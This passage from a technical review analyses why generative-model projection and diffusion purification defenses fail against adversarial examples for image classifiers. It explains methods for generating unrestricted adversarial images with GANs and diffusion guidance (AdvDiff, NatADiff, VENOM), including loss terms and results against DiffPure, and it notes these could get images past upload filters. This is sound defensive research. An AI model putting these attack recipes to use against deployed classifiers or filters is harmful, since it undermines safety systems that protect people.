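To produce both classes, G has to pass from −0.5 to 0.5 somewhere, and a continuous function cannot skip the values in between. With a slope of at most 10, the crossing takes up a stretch of latent codes at least 0.1 long. If this stretch is centred at zero, the share of samples that land in the gap is

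Φ(0.05) − Φ(−0.05) ≈ 0.04,

where Φ(t) is again the share of a bell curve below t. About 4% of the generator's output therefore lies where there are no real data.

The generator could reduce this share by crossing further out, where latent codes are rarer. If it crossed between z = 2 and z = 2.1, only about 0.5% of samples would land in the gap, but fewer than 2% would belong to class B. A steeper generator would also reduce the share, to 0.4% with a slope of 100.

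In this example, a classifier labels images above 0.35 as B and all others as A, and it makes no errors on real data. An attacker moves a clean class B image from 0.6 to 0.3. Projection onto the real data would return 0.5, the nearest real image, which the classifier would correctly label B. But G can produce 0.3 exactly, so the defense returns 0.3 and the classifier labels it A. A move of 0.25 is enough to change the label with this generator, the same as with no defense, whereas an ideal projection would require a move of 0.6, to the middle of the gap.

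The defense remains vulnerable even if the generator rarely produces such outputs, because it searches for the nearest output regardless of how probable that output is. A very steep generator might make these outputs harder to find, since gradient descent could step over the narrow range of codes that produces them. Rejecting inputs with a high reconstruction error does not help, because the generator can output 0.3 exactly, so the error is zero. Favouring probable latent codes does not help either, because the codes for the gap in this example are close to zero, where the bell curve is highest.

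The density of the output is more informative because it is lower in the gap than in either class. The generator spreads 4% of its samples over the gap and about 48% over each class, and all three intervals have width 1. A defense that could calculate this density could tell the gap from the classes.

### The topology argument

Jang and colleagues use density to describe the shape of a dataset. In their model, real data are points on separate class manifolds plus noise, which gives every point in space a density p(x). For a threshold λ, the λ-density superlevel set is the region where p(x) ≥ λ. Lowering λ makes this region grow, and its separate pieces may merge.

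Their first theorem gives conditions under which the superlevel set separates the classes. The data around any point on a manifold give it a density of at least λ*, while points more than some distance δ* from every manifold have density below λ*. So if the classes are more than 2δ* apart, the superlevel set at λ* contains every class manifold, and no connected piece of it contains more than one.

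The second theorem compares this set with the generator's output. Suppose the latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussian distributions and the data have n_X separate manifolds. Jang and colleagues argue that the latent distribution has at most n_Z separate regions of high density, and that a continuous generator cannot split a region in two. If n_Z is smaller than n_X, the superlevel sets of the generated and real data must therefore have different numbers of pieces. As a corollary, some point has a density of at least λ* under the generator but not under the real data, and a projection defense can return that point.

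This proof has a gap because it assumes that the generator turns regions of high latent density into regions of high output density, but stretching a region lowers its density. In the example above, the latent codes come from one Gaussian, yet at a threshold of 0.1 the generated data fall into two pieces, because the density between them is only about 0.04. The second theorem therefore needs a limit on how steep the generator can be.

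Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, supply such a limit. They consider data from two equally common Gaussians, each with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart. A generator with a single Gaussian as its latent distribution can match these data exactly only if its slope reaches at least

σ · exp(D² / 8σ²).

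For centres 1 apart, the required slope is about 5 when σ is 0.2 and about 27,000 when σ is 0.1. In one dimension, a steep enough continuous generator can fit both peaks exactly, so the second theorem is false as stated. If empty space separates the two classes completely, no finite slope is enough. Their bound does not depend on the number of latent dimensions, so the 4% in the example is a minimum for any generator that has that slope and gives both classes equal shares.

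Salmona and colleagues then trained models on 50,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussians centred at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A variational autoencoder (VAE), whose decoder turns random codes into data, generated many samples between the two clusters. A GAN left the gap empty but missed part of the real distribution. When they capped the GAN's slope at 1 with spectral normalization, a common way to stabilise training, its samples concentrated on one of the two clusters.

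This matters for photographs only if they form separate clusters. One study mentioned earlier found that common image datasets seem to fall into disconnected pieces. Salmona and colleagues regard the question as open, and suggest that CelebA faces may have no well-separated clusters, since ordinary generators succeed on them. The argument is therefore stronger for a dataset of distinct objects than for one of faces, where a continuous range of real people may fill the space between two classes.

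### Tests on moons, spirals and circles

Jang and colleagues tested their argument on three datasets of points in the plane: two interlocking half-circles ("two-moons"), three spiral arms, and two concentric circles. Each curve was one class, with 1,000 training points and a little noise.

Their generator was Real NVP, a reversible model that gives every point in the plane its own latent code. They trained one version without class labels, using one fewer latent Gaussian than there were classes. The second, "class-aware" version had one Gaussian per class and learned to map each Gaussian to its own class. At a density threshold of 0.01, the first version joined separate classes with bridges, while the second generally kept them apart.

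Projection failed in two ways when the generator was trained without labels. Sometimes the search started on the wrong moon and settled on the closest point there, even though the other moon was closer to the input. A bad start can cause this even with a perfect generator, and Athalye and colleagues had already found that Defense-GAN's search often missed the right image. Other times the search moved along a bridge and stopped at a point on neither moon.

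To measure the error, Jang and colleagues moved test points 0.2 away from their curve, at a right angle, and then projected them. The table gives the average distance between each projected point and its original.

| Dataset | Without class labels | Class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Class-aware training cut the average error to between 23% and 29% of its original size, which the paper rounds to 30%. Without class labels, the projection left points more than three times as far from where they started as the 0.2 perturbation it was meant to undo. On the spirals, even the class-aware version did worse than leaving the points alone.

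Avoiding bridges probably explains only part of the improvement. The class-aware defense also ran a separate search for each class and kept the best result, which helps with bad starting points. Jang and colleagues also tested both versions with the same number of starting points, each in front of a deliberately overfitted classifier. The class-aware version still produced decision boundaries closer to those of an ideal projection, but the researchers compared the boundaries only by eye.

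Having enough Gaussians does not guarantee separate classes either. When Jang and colleagues placed two latent Gaussians side by side instead of one above the other, class-aware training still produced a bridge between the moons. They suggest that a reversible model moves the Gaussians continuously into place, and the interlocking moons obstruct that movement. With the circles, the model's version of the outer circle had to have a break in it, because a Gaussian has no hole and a reversible model cannot make one. Real data lie in that break, but the generator gives them little density.

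### When the generator leaves out real images

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the generator produces only class A. The projection then moves every clean image of class B to −0.5, and the classifier labels it "A" even without an attack. A rejection threshold would catch these errors, but only by rejecting every clean image of class B.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found omissions of this kind in GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. They used a second network to label each pixel with one of 336 types of object and compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. People, cars and fences took up less of the generated church images than of the real ones.

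Bau and colleagues also looked for the closest reconstruction of individual photographs. Searching all the latent codes of a large GAN is difficult, so a poor result might only mean that the search had failed. They therefore searched for the best input to the generator's later layers. Those layers can produce everything the full generator can, so if they cannot produce an object, neither can the full generator. The missing objects were left out entirely rather than blurred or distorted. In one reconstruction, a large human figure disappeared, leaving an otherwise plausible church.

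This failure is hard for a projection defense to detect because the result looks realistic. A classifier that has to decide whether a person is present receives a convincing picture with the person missing. Pixel distance may not reveal the problem either, since a small figure accounts for little of the total difference between two images.

Better generators omit less, but even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people when generating bedrooms. Bau and colleagues measured the distance between the object statistics of real and generated bedrooms, which was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. Defense-GAN used the WGAN-GP training method, although on much simpler images. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that an ordinary GAN had difficulty reconstructing most of its training images. In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples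 using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), the objects in Defense-GAN's reconstructions of attacked images were unrecognisable.

### Copying the image also copies the attack

A defender can try to recover images missing from the generator's range by using a more flexible generator or a longer search, but either change can also make the projection reproduce more of the attacker's perturbation.

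If the learned manifold is a flat k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional image space, projection keeps roughly √(k/d) of the length of a random perturbation. For MNIST, where d is 784, it keeps about 16% of the length with 20 latent dimensions, 40% with 128 and all of it with 784. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the manifolds that generators learn are curved and attackers do not choose perturbations at random.

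Real NVP is the extreme case because every possible input has its own latent code. The nearest point the model can produce is always the input itself, so a plain search for it returns every attacked input unchanged. Jang and colleagues therefore had to add a penalty for improbable latent codes. The penalty pulls attacked points towards typical data, but it can also shift unusual clean points.

On MNIST, Defense-GAN showed the same conflict once its search ran past about 400 steps. Samangouei and colleagues' results for Fashion-MNIST are less clear. For a classifier trained on the original images, increasing the search from 25 to 1,600 steps raised clean accuracy from 76% to 91% and accuracy under attack from 39% to 50%, with no lasting decline. Perhaps the generator reproduced clothing so poorly at first that better reconstruction outweighed the extra noise. The best setting therefore varies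 with the data, and Samangouei and colleagues concede that it may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

Reconstruction error also makes small attacks harder to detect. Samangouei and colleagues tried to detect attacks by the distance between an input and its reconstruction, but found it hard to catch very small perturbations without false alarms. A clean image that the generator reproduces badly can be as far from its reconstruction as a slightly altered image that it reproduces well.

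Diffusion purification faces a similar trade-off. Adding too much noise wipes out the picture, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that adding too little can leave the perturbation in place.

### Do diffusion models also fill the gap?

Diffusion models seemed at first to avoid both kinds of mismatch. In tests by Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model left the gap between two Gaussians empty and kept both clusters. It did the same for noisy copies of a handwritten 3 and 7, although it got their proportions wrong. Salmona and colleagues suggest that applying many small denoising steps makes the whole process much steeper than the network used at each step.

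Later, in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on three narrow Gaussians and drew 100 million samples. Some samples fell in the gaps between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. The researchers call this mode interpolation. It became rarer with more training data, wider gaps and more denoising steps.

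At each step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the data's density rises fastest. Halfway between two clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The network learns a smoother version that pushes samples only weakly near the middle, so a few end up there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the true score, they saw no samples between the clusters.

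These findings need not conflict with the earlier ones. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar one-dimensional test and found only about 0.005% of samples outside the clusters, too few to notice in an ordinary histogram.

They also proved a lower limit on the density that a diffusion model gives to a point x outside the real data:

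p(x) ≥ C · exp(−S·δ − L·δ²/2)

Here δ is the distance from x to a region of real data, C is the lowest density at the edge of that region, S is the largest magnitude of the score, and L is how fast the score can change with position. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the minimum density in the gap, other things being equal. L plays much the same role as the slope limit for a GAN or VAE. But the formula gives only a minimum, which shrinks very quickly with distance, so it cannot predict how often a real model will produce images in the gap.

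With images, the measured rates are much higher. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of its output repeated a shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some with missing or extra fingers. Bhosale and colleagues measured the share of invalid images for a standard diffusion model and for latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image:

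| Images | What counts as invalid | Standard | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | a classifier is less than 98% confident | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Hands | missing, extra or malformed fingers | 23.3% | 19.7% |
| Playing cards | wrong or inconsistent symbols | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| Chessboards | an illegal position | 71.0% | 11.7% |

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Another table in the same paper gives 11% for the standard model on hands.

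Diffusion models therefore produce images that real data never contain, but these rates do not measure how often a purifier would fail. The models started from pure noise, whereas a purifier starts from a noisy copy of an actual input. Many of the invalid images would also not mislead a classifier. A hand with six fingers is still plainly a hand, and an illegal chess position can consist of perfectly drawn pieces. Images that fall between the classes a classifier has to separate are a greater threat to a defense. The MNIST figures come closest to measuring how often such images occur, although a classifier can also be unsure about a clear digit.

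*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to reduce these errors by correcting the score between clusters. Bhosale and colleagues penalise smooth scores during training. Compared with the standard model, this reduced invalid cards from 22.4% to 2.3%, but illegal chessboards only from 71% to 56%.

Removing all the smoothing would be a mistake, however. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studied training points spread along a line and showed that a smoothed score lets a model generate points between them, so it produces new data instead of repeating its training set. A projection defense needs this ability because the clean images it receives are also new. Smoothing helps if there are real images in the space between two training images, and hurts otherwise.

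Results on ImageNet suggest how hard it is for a generator to avoid invalid images without losing coverage of valid ones. No one has a reliable test for invalid natural photographs, so Bhosale and colleagues used two indirect measures. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the model covers. Their ordinary latent diffusion model scored 0.56 on precision and 0.41 on recall. The method in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) steers sampling away from likely errors, and the scores they quote for it show higher precision (0.75) but much lower recall (0.23). Their own method improved both, to 0.68 and 0.51. The comparison is approximate because the Dynamic Guidance scores come from a separate paper, but even the model with the best recall misses about half of the real images by this measure.

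## Can an image generated from scratch be an adversarial example?

An image that a generative model makes from scratch can be an adversarial example if people agree on what it shows and the classifier still gets it wrong. Attackers have made such images with GANs since 2018 and with diffusion models since 2023. These images matter for projection defenses because a defender's generator can probably reproduce an image that a similar generator made. But the attacker's generator may have produced something other than the intended class, so people have to check what the images show.

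### Dropping the requirement to start from a real image

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave these images their name. (Song had earlier led the work on PixelDefend.) Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label that people give to x, and f(x) the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are the set

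{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

An ordinary adversarial example must also lie within a distance ε of a test image that has the same true label and that f classifies correctly. Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing sign. Without that limit, the attacker can manufacture a new sign in a different font or size, which drivers would still recognise.

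An attacker who slightly perturbs an image can assume that it keeps its true label. An image generated from scratch has no original label, so the attacker needs a generator that makes images of a chosen class. Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose generator g(z, y) takes a latent code z and a class y. A classifier c learns to predict the class of real and generated images, and the generator learns to make images that c assigns to the intended class.

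To attack f, they pick a class y, draw a random code z⁰, and adjust a copy z of it by gradient descent to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where the λ's are fixed weights:

- L₀ = −log f(y′ | g(z, y)) falls as f becomes more confident that the image belongs to a wrong class y′. This term makes the image fool the classifier.
- L₁ is the average over all entries of the code of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0). It penalises any entry that moves more than ε from its random starting value. Without this term, the search might always end at the same image for a given class.
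- L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)) falls as c becomes more confident in the intended class. It should keep the picture in class y, provided that c and f tend to make different mistakes.

If the search fails to fool f, it starts again from a new random code. Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in all the MNIST experiments, so only the generator's training and the pull towards z⁰ kept those digits in their intended class.

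### Digits that fooled certified classifiers

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. A certificate is a proof that changing each pixel of a particular image by no more than a set limit cannot change the label the classifier gives it. The limit here was 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For each classifier, they generated 1,000 images of every digit, all of which the classifier got wrong. Five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each image, and the majority vote counted as its true label. Workers could also choose "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or fitted no class. When workers labelled ordinary MNIST images the same way, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

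| Classifier | Highest possible success of small-perturbation attacks | Generated images that kept the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and co-authors | 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the 5.8% is a share of real images, while the 88.8% is a share of generated images that had already fooled the classifier. The higher figure means that an attacker who keeps searching can collect errors, and that people will accept almost nine in ten of them as the intended digit. It is not the classifier's error rate on new digits.

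Song and colleagues point out that the certificates remain valid because each one covers only the neighbourhood of a particular image. If a real 3 has a certificate, the classifier assigns the label "3" to every image that differs from it by at most 0.1 in each pixel. A generated 3 that the classifier gets wrong must therefore differ from the real one by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel, as two people's handwritten 3s nearly always do.

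A small-perturbation attack can reach similar success rates with a larger budget. PGD succeeded on 86.0% of images with a budget of 0.31 and 83.5% with a budget of 0.2, but the changes were obvious. When people saw one of these images paired with a real digit, they picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated digits. Guessing would give 50%. The generated digits looked more natural, but people could still usually tell them from real ones, so many of them probably lie some way off the data manifold.

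### What the rejected images show about the generator

Workers rejected 13.4% of the images made to fool the first classifier and 11.2% of those made to fool the second. They accepted only 48.3% of the intended 1s for the first classifier and 57.3% for the second, compared with at least 80% for every other digit.

The search can succeed in two ways. It can find a good 1 that the classifier mislabels, or it can find a code for which the generator produces something other than the requested 1 and the classifier labels that image correctly. L₀ does not distinguish between these cases. If a classifier makes few mistakes on some digit, a larger share of the search's results will be generator mistakes. That may explain the result for 1, which has a simple shape.

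Song and colleagues argue that the error usually comes from the classifier rather than the generator. A generator produces an image from a few numbers, z, while a classifier takes thousands of pixel values as input. They prove that, for a linear function with independent random weights, the upper limit on the average change in an output grows with the number of inputs. A small change to z should therefore alter each pixel only a little, but those small pixel changes can together alter the classifier's scores a great deal. They believe that real networks behave similarly but do not prove it. The digit 1 is a counterexample for the first classifier, since workers rejected more than half of those images.

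A majority vote can also hide real ambiguity. Depending on the dataset, all five workers agreed on only about half of the generated images.

Tests on other classifiers give some evidence that most of the approved images are clear digits. Song and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network, then tested the approved images on networks they had not attacked. An ordinary ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, labelled 92.7% of them correctly, so the errors are largely peculiar to the attacked network.

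The adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations well, with the best published attack succeeding on 10.4% of images. Of the generated images that fooled the network, 85.2% kept their intended label. The corresponding figures were 59.9% and 84.2% for a network trained on house numbers, and 20.5% and 91.1% for one trained on CelebA faces.

### Steering a diffusion model with the attacked classifier

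GANs struggle to make convincing images of ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so attackers moved to diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers, face recognition or object detectors. Some of these attacks edit a photograph, for example by adding make-up to a face, while others generate the whole image.

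Given a text prompt for class y, a diffusion model moves the noisy image xₜ at each denoising step towards probable images of that class. An attacker can add the gradient of the attacked classifier f to this direction:

direction = ∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s · ∇ log p_f(y′ | xₜ)

Here y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and s sets the strength of the attack. The prompt steers the image towards a picture of y, while the classifier's gradient steers it towards anything f would label y′. AdvDiff, a 2024 attack, works this way.

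The weakness of this method is that it can fool an ordinary classifier just by adding faint noise to the image. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, compared AdvDiff-style images with images the same model generated without an attack and found almost no visible difference. The classifier's gradient had in effect added a small perturbation to a synthetic image, so an image generated from scratch can still be an ordinary off-manifold adversarial example.

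Collins and colleagues wanted images that resemble the mistakes classifiers make on real photographs. In one such mistake, a ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow, apparently because it associates vehicles near snowbanks with snowplows. Their method, NatADiff, makes several changes to the basic recipe:

- It shows the classifier the model's current estimate of the finished picture, because an ordinary classifier has never learned to read noisy images.
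- It averages the classifier's scores over several altered copies of the picture. Noise-like signals depend on exact pixel positions, so they tend to cancel out.
- It adds a pull towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The picture should then include some features of the wrong class while still showing the right one.
- At some steps it puts noise back and denoises again, which gives the model a chance to repair damage from the attack.

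In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) focus on keeping the picture intact. VENOM switches the classifier's gradient off once the classifier mislabels the picture, and switches it back on if later denoising undoes the error. It also smooths the attack with a moving average of past gradients. If two complete attempts fail, the gradient stays on throughout.

### High success rates, but a high error rate to begin with

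Both methods use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to attack ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share of images each classifier got wrong. The NatADiff results are for the version that picks a wrong class with a name similar to that of the true class.

| | NatADiff | VENOM |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 2,000 | 2,330 |
| ResNet-50 (attacked) | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Other ordinary classifiers | 45% to 72% | 35% to 51% |
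| Adversarially trained classifiers | 65% and 67% | 35% |

By comparison, when Collins and colleagues ran a standard small-perturbation attack on ResNet-50, other classifiers got at most 13.3% of the resulting images wrong, barely more than without an attack. The errors NatADiff causes seem to carry over to other classifiers far more readily.

But classifiers also make many errors on Stable Diffusion's images without an attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 mislabelled 60% of unattacked images. They kept only 466 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels because some prompts, such as "drake" and "black widow", were ambiguous, but ResNet-50 still mislabelled 28%. The attack may therefore account for little of VENOM's 35% against an adversarially trained network. NatADiff shows a similar pattern in a test of only 50 images. With the classifier's gradient at its weakest setting, the eight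 classifiers that Collins and colleagues had not attacked still mislabelled 26% to 38% of the images.

A picture that the classifier mislabels counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if people can see what it shows, even if nobody attacked the classifier. The high starting error rate means the attack deserves less credit, but the classifier's errors still count. It also makes it more important to know how many of the pictures show what the prompt asked for.

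Collins and colleagues asked 22 people to look at 60 NatADiff images each. Participants saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Before purification, the unattacked classifiers misclassified 64% of the images on average. Even if those errors included all of the 9% in which participants didn't see the true class, more than half of all the images would show the true class and still fool a typical classifier.

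That estimate depends on the study's choice of 148 easily recognised classes, made because untrained people often cannot tell apart classes such as dog breeds. NatADiff chooses wrong classes that are similar to the true one, so it produces many errors of this kind, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. If Stable Diffusion draws the wrong breed and the classifier correctly names the breed in the image, the attack still counts as a success.

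Success rates can even rise as the images get worse. When Collins and colleagues strengthened the pull towards the two-class prompt from 0 to 0.5, average success rose from 52.1% to 69.5% in a version with randomly chosen wrong classes. But at high settings, some pictures contained both objects and others contained only the wrong one. The researchers chose a setting of 0.2 after inspecting the images.

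Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report no human labelling. They found that two rival methods produced invalid images in nearly half of cases, and they attribute those methods' high success against other classifiers to these images. They conclude that success against the attacked classifier is the only reliable measure. But images that no longer show their intended class can inflate that measure too, so it also needs a human check of the images.

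Automatic measures of image quality do not answer the question. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's representations of two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. VENOM's score of 14.5 and NatADiff's score of 51.4 are not comparable, because VENOM compares its images with unattacked images from the same generator, while NatADiff compares its images with real ImageNet photographs.

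Collins and colleagues also measured each image set's distance to ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. The NatADiff version in the table had a distance of 95.9, slightly farther than ordinary photographs at 94.7. The version with random wrong classes was closer, at 77.3, but its general image quality was lower. So the images that transferred best from ResNet-50 to other classifiers were not the closest to ImageNet-A.

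### Returning a perturbed photograph to the manifold

Another approach starts with a real photograph and uses a diffusion model to keep the attack realistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a 2023 method by Xue and co-authors in which the attacker takes one PGD step, the diffusion model pulls the result back towards natural images, and the next PGD step starts from there.

Each round of diffusion tends to remove the changes that the model can remove, so the changes that build up should be those it preserves. A purifier with a similar diffusion model would probably preserve them too. Starting from a photograph also gives the attacker a true label and an original image to measure the size of the change against.

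ACA, also from 2023, alters the latent code of a photograph in Stable Diffusion. This can change the picture's content a good deal, so its images also need human checking. But the nine classifiers in Collins and colleagues' tests misclassified only 2.9% to 10.9% of the source photographs before any attack, so the high error rate on images that Stable Diffusion makes from prompts cannot explain ACA's success.

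### Does purification remove these images' effect?

Collins and colleagues tested all these types of image against the diffusion purifier DiffPure. They built the attacks on ResNet-50 and did not adapt them to the purifier. The table shows the share of images the classifiers got wrong. The last two columns are averages over the eight classifiers that were not the target.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DiffPure | Others | Others with DiffPure |
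|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| Classifier's gradient only (AdvDiff) | 99.9% | 42.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

PGD images barely affected the other classifiers, which misclassified 7.3% of them, but this error rate rose to 22.4% after DiffPure purified the images. Purification therefore seems to cause about 15 percentage points of error by itself. ResNet-50's error rate on purified PGD images was nearly the same as the others', which suggests that DiffPure removed the PGD attack almost completely.

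DiffPure also removed most of what the classifier's gradient had added to the AdvDiff-style images. After purification, ResNet-50 did about as badly as classifiers the attack had not targeted. The remaining error rate of around 40% may come mostly from mistakes that classifiers make on Stable Diffusion's images even without an attack.

NatADiff and ACA images kept much more of their effect. DiffPure reduced NatADiff's success rate on ResNet-50 from 99.3% to 71.3%, probably by removing the part of the attack specific to that model, but the other classifiers improved by only about five points. If a picture of a burger contains features of a banana, a purifier that preserves the picture's content will preserve those features too. A simpler defense, which averages the classifier's answers over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the image, reduced PGD's success rate to 14.5% but NatADiff's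 only to 96.6%.

VENOM's result fits a more favourable view of purification. After DiffPure, ResNet-50 still misclassified 43.7% or 45.6% of VENOM's images, depending on the table in the paper, but it had already misclassified 28% of the unattacked images. If purification added as much error here as in Collins and colleagues' tests, the expected error rate would be about 40% even if DiffPure had removed the attack entirely.

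Adversarial training gave no special protection against NatADiff. The two adversarially trained classifiers misclassified 65.3% and 66.8% of its images, close to the average for all eight classifiers. Their training covered small perturbations, but NatADiff can change the content of the whole picture.

### A purifier designed for unrestricted attacks

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, present a defense against both small perturbations and unrestricted attacks. It blurs the image to weaken fine detail, then uses a diffusion model trained for super-resolution to sharpen it again. They reason that both kinds of adversarial example lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so a small change to the pixels can undo the error.

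They tested it on images from AdvDiff, which Dai had also helped develop. Unlike Stable Diffusion, the generators were trained on the same data as the classifiers. "No attack" is the accuracy on purified ordinary images from the same generator.

| Dataset | Defense | No attack | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 95.4% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur and restore | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 91.5% | 24.8% |
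| ImageNet | Blur and restore | 97.6% | 43.1% |

The new defense did better than DiffPure on both datasets but still failed on more than half of the attacked images. It kept 68.8% accuracy against a small-perturbation attack on ImageNet, and Dai and colleagues list weaker performance on unrestricted examples among its limitations.

The DiffPure rows are more informative about purification than the earlier tests, because accuracy on unattacked generated images was above 90%, so the generator's ordinary output cannot explain the fall to 24.8%. But some of the attacked images may have lost their true label. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues rebuilt AdvDiff with Stable Diffusion, their version strongly distorted some images.

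Dai and colleagues attribute DiffPure's poor results to the attacker and the purifier using the same diffusion model. This agrees with the fixed-point argument, since a purifier should make little change to an image that its own model could have generated. Their defense uses a different model, a super-resolution model, so it is more likely to change the image. But an attacker could switch to that model too, and these tests did not cover that case because their AdvDiff images came from generators.

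The tests with informed attackers cover only small perturbations, and they are weak evidence of robustness even against those. The blurring step is designed to block the attacker's gradient, and the attacks used gradients only from the part of the defense after the blur. But a blur averages neighbouring pixels, so an attacker could easily compute its gradient or approximate it with BPDA.

### From generated images to projection defenses

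An image from a GAN lies on that GAN's learned manifold whatever latent code the attacker chooses. If a defender projected onto the same generator's outputs, a perfect search would return Song and colleagues' digits unchanged, and the classifier would still misclassify them. In practice the defender would train a separate generator, which might not reproduce the images exactly. Song and colleagues did not test this, since they attacked certified and adversarially trained classifiers without a projection step.

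Diffusion models offer no such guarantee. The classifier's gradient changes every guided denoising step, and a strong enough gradient can make the model produce an image it would almost never produce without guidance. Collins and colleagues saw this when they attacked the largest classifier they tested, using randomly chosen wrong classes as targets. The attack needed strong guidance, and the images had visible artifacts that inflated its success rate. The AdvDiff-style images also lost most of their specific effect under purification. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether such an image lies on the learned manifold.

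Generated images also share artifacts from their generator, so a classifier's errors on them may reflect a synthetic style that real photographs lack. This makes the errors weaker evidence about the data manifold. It matters less when testing a projection defense, because the defense replaces every input with a generated image before classifying it. Errors on generated images can therefore defeat the defense even if those images could not be real photographs.

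The perturbation budget is the main limit on this inference. Most defenses are meant only to stop small changes to a clean image from altering its label, and an image made from scratch has no clean original. If such an image is misclassified, it shows that the classifier makes errors on generated images, but not how close those errors are to any photograph in a test set. By the bound derived earlier, a projection defense with budget e can still be safe for a given image if the nearest error on the manifold is more than 2e away from it.

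Some systems, such as filters that check uploaded images for banned content, let an attacker submit any picture. The budget gives no protection there, and a valid generated image that gets past the filter is a real failure. For defenses that promise robustness within a budget, attacks such as Xue and co-authors' method test that promise more directly, because these attacks start from a photograph and can limit how far they move from it.

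## Does diffusion purification remove on-manifold perturbations?

Diffusion purification probably leaves most of an on-manifold perturbation in place, but the evidence is indirect. Purification greatly shrinks small perturbations, but a theoretical analysis suggests that most of the shrinkage is in off-manifold directions. The measurements that support this analysis used random perturbations, which have only a small component along the manifold.

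### Why a purifier is not a projection

The fixed-point argument applies only approximately to a diffusion purifier, because the purifier's output is random and it changes clean images too. *PurSAMERE* (2026) classifies diffusion purification as a "density-based" method, which moves an input towards regions where data are common, and separates such methods from "manifold-based" ones such as Defense-GAN.

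Let D(x, ξ) be the purified version of an image x, where ξ is all the random noise in one run. If x′ is an on-manifold adversarial example, the classifier receives D(x′, ξ) instead and may classify it correctly. The noise might move the image out of a small region of errors, and the pull towards common data might move it along the manifold, away from a sparse area between two classes. An exact projection can do neither. But the noise can also move a clean image into a region of errors.

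With very little noise, diffusion purification is almost the same as projection. According to *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023), ideal denoising approximates projection when the noise is small compared with the manifold's reach. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that, at low noise, even a roughly learned score (the direction of rising density) is enough to estimate the projection well. The fixed-point argument would therefore apply almost unchanged to a purifier that added very little noise, but such a purifier would be a weak defense.

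### How much noise to add

Choosing the noise level is a trade-off between removing the perturbation and keeping the label. *NADD* illustrates label loss with one-dimensional data that has peaks at 1 and −1. A noisy sample from the peak at 1 can follow a denoising path that ends at −1, which the paper calls a "purification error".

Suppose the peaks are very narrow and equally common, and the denoiser picks each peak with the probability that it produced the noisy value. Even without an attack, about 3% of samples from the peak at 1 end at −1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 22% do when the standard deviation is 1.

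Nie and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. With high probability, it is at most

‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S

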